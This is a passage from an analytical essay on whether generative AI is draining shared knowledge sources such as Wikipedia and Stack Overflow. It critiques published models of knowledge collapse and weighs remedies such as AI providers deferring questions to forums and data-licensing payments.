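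growth in pages = (human coefficient × human skill) + (AI coefficient × questions to AI × share admitted) − pages that go out of date

The share of AI contributions that the archive admits represents filtering by editors and moderators, and it rises with the accuracy of the AI. In the version of the model that Nettasinghe and Zhao fitted to Wikipedia, the archive admits 12% of AI contributions if they are 40% accurate, half if they are 60% accurate, and about 88% if they are 80% accurate.

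In their worst simulation, AI writes most of the archive and people learn mainly from AI. The archive's quality, human skill and model skill fall together. They conclude that stricter admission to the archive can prevent this, because a run with a higher accuracy threshold avoided it. But that run also had a human coefficient five times as high and a smaller AI coefficient, so it doesn't show whether a higher threshold would be enough on its own.

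The model also assumes part of its conclusion. It calculates AI accuracy by multiplying the archive's quality by a factor for the AI's skill, and with the settings used, that factor can't rise above about 0.73. AI contributions are therefore always worse than the archive, and each one admitted lowers the archive's quality. This assumption doesn't fit an AI that tests its own code before publishing.

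One of Nettasinghe and Zhao's simulations looks more like 2026. When they raised the rate at which models learn from human feedback from 0.03 to 0.5, the models kept improving while the archive got worse. If that is roughly what is happening, the quality of new models is a poor guide to the quality of the archive.

They then fitted the size equation to English Wikipedia data from the 33 months before and the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The human coefficient fell from 0.70 to 0.22, and the AI coefficient rose from almost zero to 0.96.

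These numbers are fitted parameters, not shares of the new pages, and nobody counted AI-written pages to get them. They also have different units. The human coefficient multiplies the number of editors who made at least five edits that month, while the AI coefficient multiplies page views in millions and the share of AI contributions admitted. If there were 40,000 such editors and 7 billion page views, and a third of AI contributions were admitted, the later coefficients would imply about 9,000 pages a month from people and about 2,200 from AI, so people would still be writing four fifths of the new pages.

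Even so, the evidence for the AI figure is weak. The model uses human page views as a proxy for demand for AI answers, and the share admitted comes from its assumptions. If new pages began to follow page views more closely after 2022 for any reason, the fit would attribute the change to AI. Brooks and colleagues instead ran detectors on the text of new English articles and flagged a little over 5% of those from 2024.

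The fall in the human coefficient has another possible explanation. In the earlier period, the best fit had 0.41% of the archive going out of date each month, or about 25,000 pages in an archive of six million. The human coefficient had to account for editors replacing all of those pages as well as adding new ones. In the later period, the fitted loss fell to almost zero, the lowest value the procedure allowed, so the human coefficient would have dropped even if editors had carried on exactly as before. Nettasinghe and Zhao tried a single rate for both periods and report that the later coefficients hardly moved, but they don't give the earlier human coefficient from that test, which is needed to settle the matter. They describe the fit as a proof of concept, not a causal test.

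### How fast shared knowledge would drain away

Acemoglu and colleagues study only the second loop. In their model of knowledge collapse, people need general knowledge to use advice about their own situation. An investor who gets an excellent recommendation from an AI tool still has to know roughly what a bond is. The more general knowledge there is, the more a person gains from learning, so when general knowledge shrinks, people have less reason to make the effort that would rebuild it.

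The decline could be slow. Suppose a field has 100 units of shared knowledge. A tenth of it goes out of date each year and people add 10 units a year, so the stock is stable. If AI then cuts people's contributions to 7 units a year, the stock will eventually settle at 70, but it will be 97 after one year and still about 88 after five. If people also respond to the smaller stock by learning less, it will end up lower than 70. A few years of good results from AI therefore can't rule out this kind of loss.

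According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, the policy that Acemoglu and colleagues derive would have governments first impose a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, so that public knowledge can recover past the tipping point, and then permanently cap the accuracy of its advice. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* describes this as politically infeasible and favours better ways of pooling what people know.

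It also raises the more basic objection that people whom AI frees from routine problems may turn to harder ones and publish what they learn, in which case the mechanism fails. This doesn't seem to have happened on Stack Overflow, where the number of advanced questions has probably fallen too, but people may be publishing their harder problems elsewhere.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is alike and that its generations don't overlap. Real communities include older people who pass on what they know, and some people who would study a subject whatever the chatbot could do. Wikipedia's long-serving editors are an example. Such people would slow a collapse, and might prevent it if enough younger people became like them.

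In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues study a theoretical model of AI that gathers people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. They find that if the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn. Specialised systems trained on one community or topic reliably help, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. By this argument, a general chatbot that replaces many specialist forums could do harm even if it were accurate about most things.

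### Why an AI provider might leave questions to the forum

An AI company also loses if people stop posting on the forums it learns from. Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI*, ask whether a company could gain by declining some questions and sending people to the forum instead.

In their example, the AI starts with no information about a new topic. In each of ten rounds, people choose between the AI and a forum, and they tend to prefer whichever is more useful. The forum's usefulness stays at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each person who uses the forum adds to the AI's training data, which makes the AI more accurate.

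An AI that always answers attracts about a third of users by the third round, although its accuracy is only 0.44, lower than the forum's. Those users add nothing to the training data, so the AI improves slowly and reaches an accuracy of 0.70 in the tenth round. If the AI stays silent for the first four rounds, everyone uses the forum, and the AI starts at 0.70 in the fifth. The company earns nothing during those four rounds, but its total revenue is about 5% higher, even after discounting later income. Users are about 8% better off, partly because nobody gets bad answers in the early rounds.

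With other numbers, silence can raise revenue but leave users worse off, or lower revenue but leave them better off. The example also has only one AI provider. Taitler and Ben-Porat point out that with several, users turned away by one company might go to a competitor instead of the forum. All the companies would gain from fresh forum data, but none would want to be the one that declined to answer, which is a tragedy of the commons.

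The model also unrealistically assumes that the forum stays equally useful however few people visit. On the Ethereum forum, waits for a first answer grew much longer as questions became scarce. If a real forum has already lost its experts, sending people back to it won't produce many good answers, so an AI company that wanted to use this strategy would have to start while the forum still worked.

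### Which knowledge people still have to publish

If models can get some knowledge without human help, it matters less whether people publish it. Whether models can do this seems to depend on whether a machine can reach the source of the knowledge and check the answer.

Much of programming meets both conditions, because an AI agent can read a new library's source code and test how it behaves. But some programming problems depend on things outside the computer. For example, someone has to be near a label printer to notice that it jams only when the roll is nearly empty.

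Reports of experience don't meet the first condition. No model can discover that there is a bar under a hotel bedroom, or what it's like to live with a particular illness, unless someone records it. Someone also has to record local facts, as Korean Wikipedia's editors found when translation couldn't supply them. Questions of taste don't meet the second condition, because no test can show which of two translations of a poem is better. Models can learn what people preferred in the past, but tastes change.

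People also rarely write down things that embarrass them or seem too minor, such as the five fixes that failed before one worked. A machine could find these things out for itself. Forum comments used to record some of them by accident, but people now tell them to chatbots, where the public can't see them.

Shumailov and colleagues expected data about genuine human interactions to become more valuable as AI text spread. If the argument above is right, most of that value will be in testimony, local detail and matters of judgement, and general explanations will be worth less. A count of a site's new posts would not distinguish between these kinds of writing. For model training, losing 90% of Stack Overflow's questions could matter less than losing 10%, depending on which questions were lost.

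### Licence payments

AI companies that need this material could pay for it. Taitler and Ben-Porat note that forums often sell their data to AI companies. Reddit and Stack Overflow both signed such agreements in 2024.

The money from a licence goes to the company that runs the site. The people who wrote the posts are not parties to the agreement, and the site's terms of use usually let the company license their posts without sharing the income. A licence can still help them indirectly if it pays for moderation tools or keeps the site open. But it does nothing to persuade someone to write up a printer fault, and contributors who resent the sale may write less, just as photographers on Unsplash uploaded less after the site released their pictures for AI training.

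Sharing the income equally wouldn't change much. If a forum earned $50 million a year from licences and had 100 million members, each would get 50 cents. Paying only for valuable posts would give fewer people a stronger incentive, since the same $50 million would buy a million answers at $50 each. But somebody would have to choose the answers, and the payments would attract people using chatbots, as curl's bug bounties did. The site would also have to check that the testimony it paid for was human and true, which review sites haven't managed to do.

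An AI company could also compensate experts by sending them questions its model can't answer. With the user's permission, it could post the question on a specialist forum and later show the user the reply with the answerer's name. The experts would get interesting problems and readers, which are much of what they lost when people stopped asking questions on forums. Taitler and Ben-Porat suggest a similar collaboration. A company could try this on one forum and count how many experts came back.
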